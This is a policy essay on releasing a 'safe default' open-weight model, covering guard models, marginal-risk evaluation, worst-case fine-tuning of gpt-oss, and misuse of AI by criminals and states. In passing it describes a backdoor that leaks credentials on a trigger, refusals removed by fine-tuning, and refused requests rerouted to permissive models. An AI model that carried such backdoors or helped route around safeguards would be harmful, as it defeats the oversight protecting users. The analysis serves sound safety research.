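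Most real requests are much easier to judge than the look-alikes in a test, so the actual false-alarm rate should be far lower. But even a 1% rate would mean 11 false alarms for every harmful request caught. An operator could reduce these by screening everything with a small guard model and passing only what it flags to a slower one that reasons about each case.

A small guard adds little computation. A model does about two operations per parameter for each token it reads or writes, so a 0.6-billion-parameter guard that checks all the input and output of an 8-billion-parameter assistant would add roughly 7.5% to the computation. An 8-billion-parameter guard would double the computation, and in strict mode it scores only 1.5 points higher on requests. A guard that writes out 300 tokens of reasoning for each decision could generate more tokens than the assistant it protects. The smallest Qwen3Guard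 is therefore a sensible choice for someone who runs a model on a laptop, and the added computation is a weak reason for a company that hosts a very large model to go without a guard.

### What guards miss

Guards mostly check for harmful content, but many of the accidents a safe default should prevent come from agents' actions. Qwen3Guard's nine categories include violence, self-harm, personal data and copyright, but none covers an agent that deletes the wrong files or cheats on a task. One category covers attempts to override a model's instructions, but the Qwen team applies it only to user input. An operator would have to pass an email through the guard as well to have a chance of catching an instruction hidden in it.

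Attackers also now use long, code-like passages that models mistake for genuine instructions, Gray Swan's co-founder Zico Kolter warned, as iAfrica reports. A guard trained on last year's attacks may not recognise these passages. And because the weights of these guards are public, attackers can revise a prompt on their own copy until it passes, without anyone noticing the failed attempts.

Everyone who installs a guard model inherits the developer's judgments built into its categories. Qwen3Guard has a category for politically sensitive topics, defined as deliberate falsehoods about governments, historical events or public figures. An operator in another country might not want to rely on Alibaba's classifier for what counts as false about a government. The operator could ignore flags in that category or use a guard that applies a policy the operator writes.

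A guard protects only operators who keep it on. A bank that installs one on its own chatbot has no reason to bypass it, but people who want to cause harm do. Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor quoted in CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, calls the safeguards on open-weight models "effectively meaningless", which is fair for that second group.

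Developers can partly avoid this limit by using a guard during training. The Qwen team used Qwen3Guard to reward a model for safe answers, and reports that the model became much safer without becoming less helpful overall. Because the improvement is in the weights, users get it without installing anything. As with other safety training, someone can still remove it by training the model further.

### Who has to supply the controls

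Microsoft and Nvidia both signed the industry letter in favour of open weights. In joint guidance in October 2026, they warned that organisations running open-weight models may have to supply safeguards that a closed model's provider would handle, according to Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises*. Open-weight models often arrive as bare files, and a provider's protections "are no longer universally enforceable".

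The guidance covers 30 types of risk in five categories: cybersecurity, data protection, content, human interaction with AI, and bias. Its first practical advice is to "establish provenance before behavior". A company should check the model file's cryptographic signature to confirm that the developer published it and no one has altered it since. If there is no signature, the company should record this as an open risk.

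Behavioural tests can't replace that check. The security company ProjectDiscovery hid a backdoor in an Alibaba model using a public dataset and a rented graphics processor. When the altered model ran inside a coding tool and encountered its trigger, it leaked the project's login credentials. A company could test such a model for weeks without triggering the backdoor. A guard model probably wouldn't help either, unless it checked the output for credentials.

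Microsoft and Nvidia recommend several layers of control for a running model, which operators can update faster than a developer can retrain the model. These include filters on inputs and outputs, limits on who can use the system and how often, and human oversight. The companies also advise operators to watch for new misuse techniques and newly reported flaws. Help Net Security describes the document as the first in a series.

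A company with a security department can follow this advice, but a shop owner who installs a free chatbot probably won't read it, which is a good reason to build the controls into products. Microsoft plans to offer Nvidia's guard models through Foundry, its platform for building AI applications. These models detect harmful content, jailbreak attempts and leaks of sensitive data. If Microsoft turned them on by default, customers would get the protection without doing anything.

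More and more operators probably need such help. Nearly six in ten senior executives at large companies told the consultancy Capgemini they planned to use more open-weight models over the next year, according to Cybernews' *Open-weight AI models test cybersecurity defenses*.

Nvidia followed up the guidance on December 1 by releasing free software called Model Risk Bench. Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA and Microsoft Develop New AI Risk Controls for Open Models* reports that the software combines shared definitions of risks, tests for them and further training to correct the weaknesses the tests find. Artificial Analysis uses the same list of risks in its new Safety Index, which tests models on both harmful and legitimate requests so that a model can't do well by refusing everything. Publishing such tools doesn't guarantee that a company uses them well, and Nvidia's own Nemotron 3.5 Super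 VL was the easiest model to hijack in results Gray Swan published the same day.

### Evidence of uptake

Researchers reuse each other's safety work. Lambert and colleagues took many of their safety prompts from earlier public datasets, including one made for WildGuard. The Qwen team, at a Chinese company, largely followed the English test settings that American researchers had developed for WildGuard. *The Forgotten Shield* (2026), a study of medical models, uses Qwen3Guard to judge whether answers are safe. In its example, a user asks how to make a bomb, the assistant declines, and the guard labels the answer safe.

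This is weaker evidence about products, because using a guard model to grade an experiment does not protect customers. The Qwen team says guard models are widely used for filtering, but it has an interest in the claim and gives no figures. Özcan and colleagues found that safety practices differ greatly between developers and that there is no commonly adopted standard for releasing advanced models. The differences should have been smaller if developers had copied the best published methods.

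Two years before Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro, Ai2 had published tens of thousands of prompts for training models to resist manipulation, but K3.1 Pro was still very easy to manipulate. Moonshot may not have trained on data like Ai2's, in which case more publicity or a subsidy might get developers to use it. Or Moonshot may have trained on such data and found that it didn't work against newer attacks, in which case developers need better methods, and spreading the old ones more widely would achieve little.

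Download counts can't be used to work out what share of deployments have a guard model. If a guard had a hundredth as many downloads as the model it protects, the share could still be well above or below 1%, because downloads are only a rough measure of use and one copy of a guard can check several models. Download counts also leave out companies that use a hosted moderation service, and they don't measure whether anyone acts on the guard's warnings. The share matters as much as the guard's accuracy, because a guard that stops 90% of harmful answers in 10% of deployments stops 9% of them overall.

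Recipes are a little easier to trace. People who upload a model to Hugging Face can list the datasets they used, so anyone can count the models whose listings include the Tülu 3 data. This count would miss models from developers who don't list their data, probably including most large companies. It would also include models that used only the mathematics examples.

### How to tell whether sharing changed anything

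Comparing downloads of a training recipe's separate parts would be an easy first test of whether publishing it spreads safety as well as capability. If ten times as many people downloaded Tülu 3's mathematics examples as its safety examples, publication would mainly have spread capability. If most downloaded the full mixture, the safety data would at least have reached the people who train models.

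A better test would measure behaviour before and after a method became available. Gray Swan publishes its results for anyone to examine and cite, so repeated rounds of the same tests could provide the data. If A is the hijacking rate for models whose developers adopted a published defence and B is the rate for the others, the estimated effect is

(A_after − A_before) − (B_after − B_before)

If, to use invented numbers, the rate fell from 60% to 35% among developers who adopted a defence and from 60% to 50% among those who didn't, the effect would be −15 percentage points. Subtracting the non-adopters' change removes improvements that would have happened anyway. Developers who adopt a defence may also care more about safety, so some of the 15 points could come from other things they did.

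The publisher could avoid this problem with an experiment. If 80 small developers applied for free engineering help with a recipe, the publisher could give the help to 40 of them at random and test everyone's models six months later. If the models from the 40 were clearly safer, that would show that cost had been holding developers back. If the 40 took the help and their models were no safer, the recipe itself would be at fault.

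Microsoft could run a similar experiment on guards by switching them on by default for a random half of new Foundry customers. After three months, it could record how many customers in each half had a guard running and how many had turned one off because of false alarms.

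## Whether a strong safe release raises what every open model can do

A published recipe can spread capability along with safety, and the weights of a strong model can spread much more capability. To draw people away from Kimi K3.1 Pro or GLM-5.3, a safe model has to be better at something people want. But developers usually justify an open release by arguing that it adds little to what anyone can already download, and supporters of a safe default will find that argument hard to make for a model good enough to get people to switch.

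The proposed solution is to release a model that is better at useful tasks but no better at dangerous ones. This is sometimes fairly easy, because people don't always choose the most capable model. gpt-oss became popular even though DeepSeek had more capable models, and a safe model could also compete on price or reliability. It is harder when people choose a model for programming or science, because those skills overlap with hacking and dangerous biology. Whether a release counts as "no better" also depends on what the developer compares it with.

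### Measuring what a release adds

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, set out a method for estimating marginal risk. If A stands for the models and tools people already have, m for the new model and R for the expected harm, the marginal risk of releasing m is

R(A + m) − R(A)

*Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) lists the method's six steps. To apply them to phishing, an evaluator would specify who the attackers are, find out how much phishing happens without open models, and check how much of it existing filters stop. The evaluator would then look for evidence that the new model makes phishing worse, ask how hard the extra attacks would be to defend against, and state the assumptions behind the answer. Kapoor and colleagues often found the evidence lacking in earlier work on the risks of open models.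 The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* reports that most evaluations still don't compare models systematically with what already exists.

The choice of A can change the answer completely. Suppose the risk was 10 units with 2023 technology, is 40 today and would be 42 after the release. The release would add only 2 units to today's risk, but leave it 32 units above the 2023 level. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* points out that developers are inconsistent about which comparison they use.

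### OpenAI's worst-case study of gpt-oss

In a comment to the US government, OpenAI (2024) argued that developers should modify an open model in the ways a malicious user could, then test it. Eric Wallace, Olivia Watkins and colleagues at OpenAI tested gpt-oss this way before its release in August 2025 and described the results in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*.

They imagined an attacker with technical skill and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but without the means to train a comparable model from scratch. Acting as that attacker, they made a version of gpt-oss that almost never refused. They also trained one version to be as good as they could make it at biology and another at hacking. They compared these versions with o3, a closed OpenAI model, and in biology also with the open models DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

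| Test | Compared with o3 | Compared with open models |
|---|---|---|
| Practical knowledge about biological threats | One point better | About level with Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in laboratory protocols | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek |
| Fixing failed experiments | Worse | Better than all three |
| Long answers about creating biological threats | Worse | No clear difference |
| Four outside biology tests by SecureBio | About level on average | 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek with browsing |
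| Professional-level hacking challenges | Worse | Not compared |
| Attacks on simulated networks | Both scored zero without hints | Not compared |

Wallace and colleagues concluded that gpt-oss might add a little to what open models could do in biology but would not substantially advance the frontier. This conclusion contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the model.

The comparison probably exaggerates gpt-oss's lead in biology, because the researchers didn't give the other open models the same extra training. When they tested the released version of gpt-oss without web browsing, another open model did about as well on most of the tests. But they had limited training data and fairly simple tools, so a better-equipped attacker might have got more out of gpt-oss. They also compared gpt-oss with other open models only in biology. For hacking ability, they compared it only with o3, a closed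 model.

Extra hacking training barely helped gpt-oss. Most of its failures came from general weaknesses, such as poor time management and trouble using tools, rather than a lack of hacking knowledge. That was reassuring about gpt-oss, but it suggests a model could become much better at hacking simply by becoming a better agent.

OpenAI also asked whether the altered model reached its "High" level of danger, which in biology means giving novices meaningful help to create known threats. It judged that gpt-oss did not, partly because o3 had stayed below that level. It is unclear how far below o3 was. METR (2025), which evaluates AI models, reviewed the study's methods and noted that o3 had already beaten expert baselines on three of four biology evaluations. OpenAI said it had fixed its thresholds in advance but didn't share them.

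METR made 17 recommendations, and OpenAI adopted nine. METR considered five of its six most urgent recommendations implemented and the sixth, on clear criteria for "High", only partly addressed. Its review was narrow. OpenAI didn't ask METR whether releasing the weights was a good idea, and the review didn't cover what would happen if a well-funded biology company retrained gpt-oss extensively and published the result, although later users could build on that version just as easily.

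### Many small steps

None of the models in OpenAI's hacking tests broke into a simulated network without hints. Eleven months after gpt-oss came out, British and American evaluators reported that Kimi K3 had completed a 32-step attack on a simulated network in one of ten attempts. The networks were different, so the results aren't directly comparable, but open models have clearly become much better at hacking. A developer that used Kimi K3 as its baseline could release a model far better at hacking than gpt-oss and still report a small marginal risk.

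The ratchet objection to marginal risk is that small increases that each look acceptable can add up to a large one. Wallace and colleagues gave this warning themselves and wanted developers to consider absolute risk too. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) argues that companies or regulators must first settle on a stable level of tolerable risk.

A marginal rule allows a release if the new model is no more dangerous than the most dangerous model already available, plus whatever increase evaluators accept. A fixed rule allows it if the model's danger is within a fixed limit. Under the marginal rule, one careless developer can release a much more dangerous model, and the rule then allows every careful developer to release one just as dangerous.

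*Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) found this kind of reasoning in the safety frameworks of at least six of the 13 organisations that had published one. These frameworks referred, explicitly or implicitly, to risk relative to competitors' models. OpenAI's let the company relax its safeguards if a rival released a dangerous model without comparable ones, but only if the change didn't meaningfully increase overall risk. OpenAI also had to announce the change and remain more protective than the rival. Williams and colleagues observe that an aviation company could hardly persuade a regulator to accept weaker safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths.

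Once other developers have passed the fixed limit L, waiting alone may reduce the danger very little. NTIA, a US government agency, weighs the marginal benefits of open-weight models as well as their marginal risks, and prevented accidents should count as a benefit.

But the claim that malicious people could simply use another model holds only if they know about that model, can switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using both. Williams and colleagues doubt that these conditions hold. The first two are especially doubtful for a safe default model, because its developer tries to make it famous and easy to run. An attacker who would never have found or managed to set up an obscure model may well start with the default. A developer that wants its model to become the default should therefore set a lower limit on dangerous ability than an obscure competitor with the same benchmark scores could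 justify.

### Better at work and no better at hacking

Moonshot tried to separate useful from dangerous ability in Kimi K3.1 Pro. It removed data related to cyberattacks from the model's training text and practice tasks but kept general programming, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*. The company said it did not want to release open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability".

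These are Moonshot's own figures, mostly from the table that IT之家 published with the release of the weights. The last two columns measure how well a model finds and exploits software flaws.

| Model | Command-line work (Terminal-Bench 4.0) | Moonshot's internal hacking test | ExploitBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 65.7% | 81.0% | 74.7% |
| Similar version without the cyber reductions | – | 90.5% | – |
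| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 42.3% | 85.7% | – |
| GLM-5.3 | 41.8% | 57.1% | 54.4% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (closed) | 66.4% | – | 91.0% |

Compared with DeepSeek's model, K3.1 Pro fits the proposed solution well, scoring 23 points higher on useful computer work and almost five points lower on the hacking test. But it beat GLM-5.3 on both, and it was better at hacking than its predecessor. The reductions lowered K3.1 Pro's score on the internal test by only about a tenth.

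ExploitBench gives more reason for concern. In July, the British and American evaluators measured Kimi K3 at 32%. If Moonshot ran the test in a similar way, the score more than doubled within one generation, despite the reductions. Moonshot may not regard this as breaking its promise, because "absolute frontier" could include closed models, and K3.1 Pro is well below Claude Opus 5.5. But for someone worried about misuse, the best open model is the better comparison, because attackers can't download Claude Opus 5.5 and change it.

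The reductions may also be reversible. According to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, K3.1 Pro is Kimi K3 with much more training after pretraining. A very similar model, the version that scored 90.5%, learned the missing skills, so someone with suitable exercises might be able to teach them to K3.1 Pro. OpenAI's attempt to do this with gpt-oss failed mainly because gpt-oss was a weak agent, which K3.1 Pro is not.

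Mistral made the opposite choice with Large 4, whose weights came out the same week. iXBT's *Mistral открыла веса ИИ-модели с триллионом параметров* (2026) reports that Mistral advertises the model's score of 51% on an index of finding, reproducing and safely fixing software flaws. Mistral also says that the model refuses 96.6% of harmful requests, the highest rate among open models, according to the same article. Security teams may prefer Large 4 to a model that has lost some of its hacking ability. If they do, a developer that follows Moonshot's approach will lose users. But Mistral's approach depends on refusals that someone can remove with further training.

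A model that is no better than existing models at any dangerous task could still add danger when combined with them. Williams and colleagues cite research showing that people can do more harm with two models than with either alone. For example, an attacker might use a very capable safe model to plan a long project and give the steps it refuses to an older model without safeguards. A developer that tests only its own model would miss this risk.

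### How a release helps other developers

The most direct way to benefit from a release is to build on its weights. Perplexity, an American search company, trained DeepSeek R1 further in 2025 and published the result as R1-1776. It also appears to have used R1 in its Deep Research tool within about a month of R1's release. Perplexity didn't have to pretrain a model of R1's quality for either product. A company that cares less about safety could take the same shortcut by building on a safe model.

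Developers can also train on a model's answers. DeepSeek used R1's answers to train smaller Qwen and Llama models, which came from two other companies, and published the results as R1-Distill. This brought R1's reasoning ability to models small enough for a home computer. Other people then released versions without refusals, two of which Wallace and colleagues cite. Developers can also train on the answers of closed models, as Ai2 did with GPT-4o's answers in Tülu 3. But the developer of a closed model can at least look for customers who copy answers on a large scale and cut them off.

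Published weights also reveal a model's architecture. Moonshot's Kimi K2 has a design very similar to that of DeepSeek-V3, released about half a year earlier. Training methods spread mainly through papers and code, as Ai2's RLVR did. A developer that wants people to use its safe model but doesn't want to help its rivals can therefore publish the weights and safety data but keep its best methods for raising capability secret.

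Competitive pressure is harder to trace. A week after Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3, Nvidia, Microsoft and others published their letter in support of open-weight models. Shepard (2026) writes in *Nvidia, Microsoft lead call for open-weight AI models after Kimi* that K3 had rattled investors and led policymakers in Washington to consider a crackdown. Within the following weeks, a major American lab returned to open weights, according to Mozilla. It may well have planned to do so before K3. Pressure also doesn't always speed up releases. Moonshot released Kimi K2 on July 11, 2025, and OpenAI announced the next day that it would delay its own open model for more safety tests, according to TechTarget's *China startup Moonshot AI rivals U.S. with cheap open model*.

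### Whether others would have got there anyway

Supporters of a safe default reply that a release affects who leads more than what is possible. If a comparable model already exists or is a few months away, they argue, the safe one makes the same abilities available slightly sooner at most. OpenAI made a broader version of this point in 2024, when it told the US government that the frontier capabilities of the time would eventually spread widely.

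The timing of releases around DeepSeek R1 and gpt-oss mostly supports them:

| Date | Release |
|---|---|
| January 2025 | DeepSeek R1, followed within days by Moonshot's Kimi K1.5 |
| June 30, 2025 | Baidu makes Ernie 4.5 open |
| July 11, 2025 | Kimi K2 |
| During OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss | Qwen3 Thinking |
| August 2025 | gpt-oss |
| Within weeks of gpt-oss | Open models of similar capability from DeepSeek and Alibaba |
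| November 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking |

Moonshot couldn't have developed Kimi K1.5 in the few days after R1 came out, so at least two Chinese companies had been working on similar models independently. Several strong open models appeared just before gpt-oss, and the DeepSeek and Alibaba models that followed it came too soon to have been trained from scratch in response. Özcan and colleagues note that neither company presented a comparable risk evaluation. Kimi K2 Thinking came out three months after gpt-oss, but Moonshot built it on K2, which was older than gpt-oss, according to t3n's *Kimi K2 Thinking*. If OpenAI had kept gpt-oss private, the best open models at the end of the year would probably have been much the same.

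R1 is a more mixed case. Moonshot had something similar almost at once, but Perplexity and many smaller developers used R1's weights or answers to make things they probably would not have made alone. The release may have helped smaller developers a lot while doing little for the leading labs. This matters for safety because smaller developers are less likely to have the staff to test what they publish.

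We can also learn little from these cases about a model that is far ahead of the rest, because gpt-oss was close to its open competitors. If a leading American company published its best model as a safe default, other open developers could gain several months at once, and they might keep that gain. A release that only brings one step forward by two months has no lasting effect once a rival would have taken the same step. But if the open frontier normally advances one step every two months, and access to the new model makes each later step 10% shorter, then after 12 steps open models would be 2.4 months ahead of where they would otherwise have been, and the lead would keep growing.

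### What would settle the question

Developers could resolve many of these cases by publishing when they began pretraining and when they settled on the architecture. If both dates came before a rival's release, the release can't have influenced the base model, though it could still have helped with later training.

Capability scores alone are too imprecise to show whether a release helped other open models. Mozilla reports that Epoch AI found an average gap of 8 points, or about four months, between open and closed models. At that rate, a release that sped up a competitor by one month would raise the competitor's score by about 2 points, but the plausible range for Kimi K2.6's score was 11 points wide. If that is a 90% range and errors are independent, researchers would need roughly 20 comparable models before the release and 20 after it to detect a 2-point change. They would also have to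 rule out other causes, such as new chips.

An experiment could directly measure how much a release helps other developers. Two equally skilled teams would build the same assistant, one with access to the new model's weights and answers and the other with only older open models. If the first team reached the target score for $2 million and the second needed $3 million, the release would have saved a third of the cost. The organisers could run the same comparison on closely monitored hacking tasks. A release would largely avoid the dilemma if it made useful assistants much cheaper to build without lowering the cost of building a good hacking model.

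## Whether the highest-risk actors use the default

Criminals, spies and terrorists can download a safe model as easily as anyone else. Whether its release makes them more or less dangerous depends on what they would have used otherwise. A safe default could attract many of them if they want the easiest good model, but few if they want one that nobody can monitor.

Malicious users differ in both skill and aim, and probably choose models for different reasons:

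| Type of actor | Usual aim | What probably matters most in a model |
|---|---|---|
| Opportunists | Quick money, harassment or revenge | Convenience |
| Organised criminals | Steady income from theft, fraud or extortion | Capability at low cost |
| States | Espionage, propaganda and weapons | Capability, plus secrecy for sensitive work |
| Would-be mass killers | As many deaths as possible | Freedom from monitoring, with enough capability |

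Anthropic studied 832 accounts it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, and concluded that high-risk actors now stand out by how well they coordinate AI systems, not by their technical skill. An opportunist could therefore become a serious attacker without learning much about hacking.

### Criminals who steal access to closed models

Many of the criminals in recent reports used closed models. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2025) describes someone with only basic coding skills who sold ransomware written by AI. A person like this needs a model that can do the programming, and a popular assistant is the obvious one to try first.

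More organised criminals put a lot of effort into getting access to paid or unreleased models. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding money not to publish it, stole a victim's API key (a password that lets software use a paid AI service) and used it to run attacks for about three weeks. A Russian-speaking criminal attacked roughly thirty AI companies in about four days in a failed attempt to reach an unreleased Claude model. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reports that attackers use software to open premium accounts in bulk and pool accounts from several providers.

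Even products advertised to criminals as independent may depend on closed models. Google found that one of them, Xanthorox, relied on jailbroken commercial services.

These criminals could have downloaded an open-weight model with its refusals removed, but they probably preferred closed models because those were better. With stolen access, the victim also pays for the computing, and the activity appears under the victim's name. The best open models need expensive hardware, so a free model can cost a criminal more than a stolen closed one. But if a safe default were nearly as capable as the closed models, it could give these criminals the capability they now steal, and no provider could ban them.

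A criminal who does use a safe model may also never trigger a refusal. Anthropic describes a Chinese app studio that used Claude to run over 4,700 fake dating profiles and talked to at least 25,000 people through them in two weeks. The studio's instructions looked like ordinary role-play, and no single conversation revealed the fraud. Anthropic could at least ban the accounts and warn other AI companies. If the studio had run a safe open-weight model on its own servers, the model would probably have complied too, and nobody could have revoked the studio's access. Drawing fraudsters away from closed services could therefore do more harm than good.

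### States use more than one model

State-backed groups also use closed models for their capability. Anthropic reports that a hacking group with apparent links to Russian intelligence used Claude to rebuild its malware whenever security software detected it. Google Threat Intelligence Group saw APT45, a North Korean group, send thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse software flaws and check whether exploits worked.

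Secrecy matters more for some work. Anthropic banned a China-based military researcher who had used Claude to build software for planning attacks on air defences, whose default scenario had 12 targets in Taiwan. The researcher also ran another model on an internal network and connected the software to that model. A weapons team in Yemen had built simulation tools that worked offline, so banning its Claude accounts didn't stop all of its work.

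Other groups plan with one model and carry out the work with another. Axios' *Foreign adversaries are using multiple AI tools to power hacks* (2025) reports that Chinese-language accounts used ChatGPT to improve phishing software they wanted to run on DeepSeek. Ukraine's computer emergency team, CERT-UA, reported in July 2025 that malware it linked to the Russian group APT28 got its commands from an open-weight Qwen model. The attackers used a copy hosted on Hugging Face rather than running their own, so convenience evidently matters to some state hackers too.

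OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes how the company banned two groups of accounts that probably belonged to Chinese propagandists, who had used ChatGPT to write posts against American data centres and tariffs. OpenAI found this ironic. It couldn't say why they chose an American model when a Chinese strategy for such operations emphasises Chinese open-weight models that run locally.

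The operators may have found ChatGPT better or easier to use. But OpenAI then published what they had written, which gives similar operators a good reason to follow the strategy next time. A safe default would give them one more local model to choose from, and a state has the staff to remove the model's safeguards.

### What providers cannot see

Most of these cases come from companies reporting on their own services, so they are poor evidence of how many malicious people use open models. Suppose 10,000 people use AI for crime, half with closed models and half with open ones, and closed providers catch a tenth of the people doing so on their services. The providers would find 500 cases, all involving closed models, and they would find the same 500 if another 50,000 people were misusing open models on their own computers.

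The companies also choose which cases to publish. Anthropic writes that its examples "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel ones it found. A company that sells closed models has an interest in showing that monitoring works, although publishing these cases also means admitting that criminals used its product.

Investigators who start from the attack avoid some of this bias, but they often can't tell which model the attacker used. Google Threat Intelligence Group discovered that criminals were planning a mass attack using a previously unknown software flaw. The style of the code convinced its analysts that an AI model had helped. They didn't believe it was Gemini, but they didn't identify the model, which could have been an open one.

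10a Labs found seemingly malicious applications on GitHub, which suggests that criminals use open models, but the number of applications doesn't show how many people used them or whether they harmed anyone.

The reports show that some capable attackers value closed models enough to steal access or return after a ban, but not that most attackers do.

### Offenders who want a model nobody controls

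The evidence on images of child sexual abuse comes from what offenders publish and share rather than from AI companies' customer records. Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic abuse material.

The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity, finds child sexual abuse material and gets it removed. Its report *Harm without limits* (2026) counts 8,029 AI-generated images and videos in 2025 that showed realistic child sexual abuse. The number of videos rose from 13 in 2024 to 3,443 in 2025. The IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)* notes that open-source video models became much more widely available in 2025. It also cautions that the count depends on where IWF analysts look and what the public reports, so the true increase could be smaller or larger.

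Offenders share customised models that run offline, where no company can block a request or close an account. In December 2025, IWF analysts found 202 of these models on a single dark-web forum, including some that offenders had trained on images of known victims.

A safer image model is very unlikely to win over offenders, however good its pictures are, because it wouldn't make the abuse images they want. Many ordinary users stayed with Stable Diffusion 1.5 when version 2.0 came out, and offenders have a much stronger reason to keep an old model. Safer products might still affect people who act on impulse. The IWF warns that single applications can now produce abuse images with very little effort, so some new offenders may use whatever app is at hand rather than customise a model themselves.

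### Biologists and permissive models

There is much less public evidence about would-be mass killers. The most relevant may be five cases Anthropic published in September 2026 about scientists whose work could help someone make biological weapons. Anthropic doesn't claim that any of the scientists intended harm.

In one case, a platform gave dozens of life scientists access to several AI models. Some of the scientists were planning experiments that could make the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade immunity. The platform's developer built a system so that if Claude would refuse a request, the request went to a more permissive model from another company. Anthropic banned the accounts in May 2026, but the operator was back within days. Someone could use the same method to combine a safe default model with one that has no safeguards.

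In another case, a researcher was planning work on bird flu viruses that had adapted to mammals. Filters blocked this work on Anthropic's stronger models, so the researcher used two of its weakest ones. Anthropic estimates that these models gave only limited help. Strict safeguards on a strong model can therefore push a determined user towards a weaker one. However, these filters ran on Anthropic's own servers, and a developer can't rely on such filters once it has released a model's weights.

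Someone who wanted to start a pandemic would have even more reason to avoid monitoring, because one suspicious conversation could lead to an arrest. But not everyone who wants to cause such harm is careful. Anthropic observes that people who state a malicious aim openly are often unsophisticated. If the default model is safe, some of them might ask it for help, get a refusal and give up.

### Greenblatt's estimate

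In 2025 the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt estimated that open-weight models that could significantly help amateurs make biological weapons would cause about 100,000 more deaths a year in expectation than if only closed models with good safeguards had this ability.

Most of these deaths come from a small chance of a disaster on the scale of COVID, which killed around 30 million people. Greenblatt thought open models would raise the chance of such a pandemic by somewhat more than 0.1% a year. At exactly 0.1%, the expected toll is

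0.001 × 30,000,000 = 30,000 deaths a year

Reaching 100,000 takes an increase of about 0.33% a year, or some chance of a pandemic much worse than COVID. The actual number would be zero in almost every year.

Greenblatt considered the estimate very uncertain, mainly because nobody knows how many bioterrorists are even slightly competent. A widely publicized early attack could also inspire imitators, as happens with mass shootings. One reader thought 0.1% was too low. Another thought it was too high, because terrorists rarely choose the most damaging methods, even when cheap ones are available.

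He valued each life at $1 million to $10 million, which put the damage at $100 billion to $1 trillion a year. He doubted that the ordinary benefits of open weights were worth that much, but still thought people worried about AI takeover shouldn't campaign against releasing open-weight models.

His reason was that he feared later AI systems far more. He put the chance of an AI takeover at roughly 30%, and expected AI to kill perhaps 20% of humanity on average, through takeover or otherwise. Open models let outside researchers study alignment. They also make the public more aware of what AI can do. He thought these benefits probably reduced the larger risk enough to outweigh the deaths. He also thought that opposing open weights would be politically damaging, because they are popular. But he wouldn't campaign for release either, because the expected death toll was high and the benefit uncertain.

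This argument depends mostly on how much larger one risk is than the other. Twenty percent of 8.2 billion people is about 1.6 billion, so a year of open releases would offset 100,000 deaths if it reduced the larger risk by one part in 16,000. Nobody can measure an effect that small, and the releases could easily increase the risk instead. Greenblatt himself notes that open models might help outsiders make AI more capable, which would probably increase the risk.

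Developers may also be able to support safety research without releasing their strongest models. One critic found little sign that safety researchers had used the full versions of DeepSeek's V3 and R1, and thought these researchers mostly worked with models of 8 to 32 billion parameters. Models of that size will probably become dangerous later than the largest ones, so developers could keep releasing them for longer. Supporters of larger releases answer such objections by saying they expect researchers to use bigger models as the tools improve.

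Greenblatt would probably oppose open weights once models could considerably speed up AI research, perhaps making algorithms improve 1.5 times as fast, or could copy themselves and survive without human help. He was less sure about models that could speed up the development of new biological weapons, but expected the danger from them to be much higher. Even before that point, he wanted developers to leave virology out of the training data and support better screening of DNA orders.

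His estimate compares open release with no open release. If people can already download a model that helps amateurs this much, releasing another adds fewer deaths. A safe default would reduce deaths only if it stopped some attackers without giving the others better help.

### When a safe release breaks even

An example with invented numbers shows how these two effects compare. Suppose 100 people want to cause a mass-casualty attack, and each has a 1% chance of success with the models available today. That gives 1.0 expected success. A developer then releases a safe model that is better than those models:

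- If its safeguards hold, 10 of the 100 use it, get refusals and give up. The other 90 carry on as before, which gives 0.9 expected successes.
- If its safeguards fail, all 100 use it without them, and each now has a 1.5% chance. That gives 1.5.

If the safeguards hold with probability q, the release breaks even when

0.9q + 1.5(1 − q) = 1

so q has to be about 83%. The required probability is this high because the release prevents only 0.1 attacks if all goes well and adds 0.5 if it doesn't.

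More generally, let s be the share of attackers who give up and u the proportional increase in everyone's chance of success if the safeguards fail. The release breaks even at

q = u / (s + u)

In the example, s is 0.1 and u is 0.5. Changing only the share who give up gives these results:

| Attackers who give up if the safeguards hold | Probability of holding needed to break even |
|---|---|
| 2% | 96% |
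| 5% | 91% |
| 10% | 83% |
| 50% | 50% |

The 5% row could describe a case where 10 people get refusals and half of them then try another model. People planning mass murder have good reason to look elsewhere, so the top rows seem more realistic than the bottom one.

Current safeguards also rarely survive a deliberate attempt to remove them. If q were only 10% and 10 people still gave up, the release would break even only if a failure raised each attacker's chance from 1% to at most about 1.011%. The model without its safeguards would therefore have to give attackers almost nothing new. That could be true if equally dangerous models were already available, or if the developer had kept the dangerous knowledge out of the model.

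### Who could be drawn away, and how to find out

Crowding out is most likely to work on opportunists. They use what is easy to find, and some will give up after a refusal. It might also reach criminals who want a cheap assistant for routine work, but much of that work looks innocent to the model. It has little to offer states with secret projects or offenders who want abuse images, and it would probably miss any careful would-be mass killer. (Bostrom and Yudkowsky's arguments about the dangerous few apply most strongly to people who are patient enough to choose their tools.)

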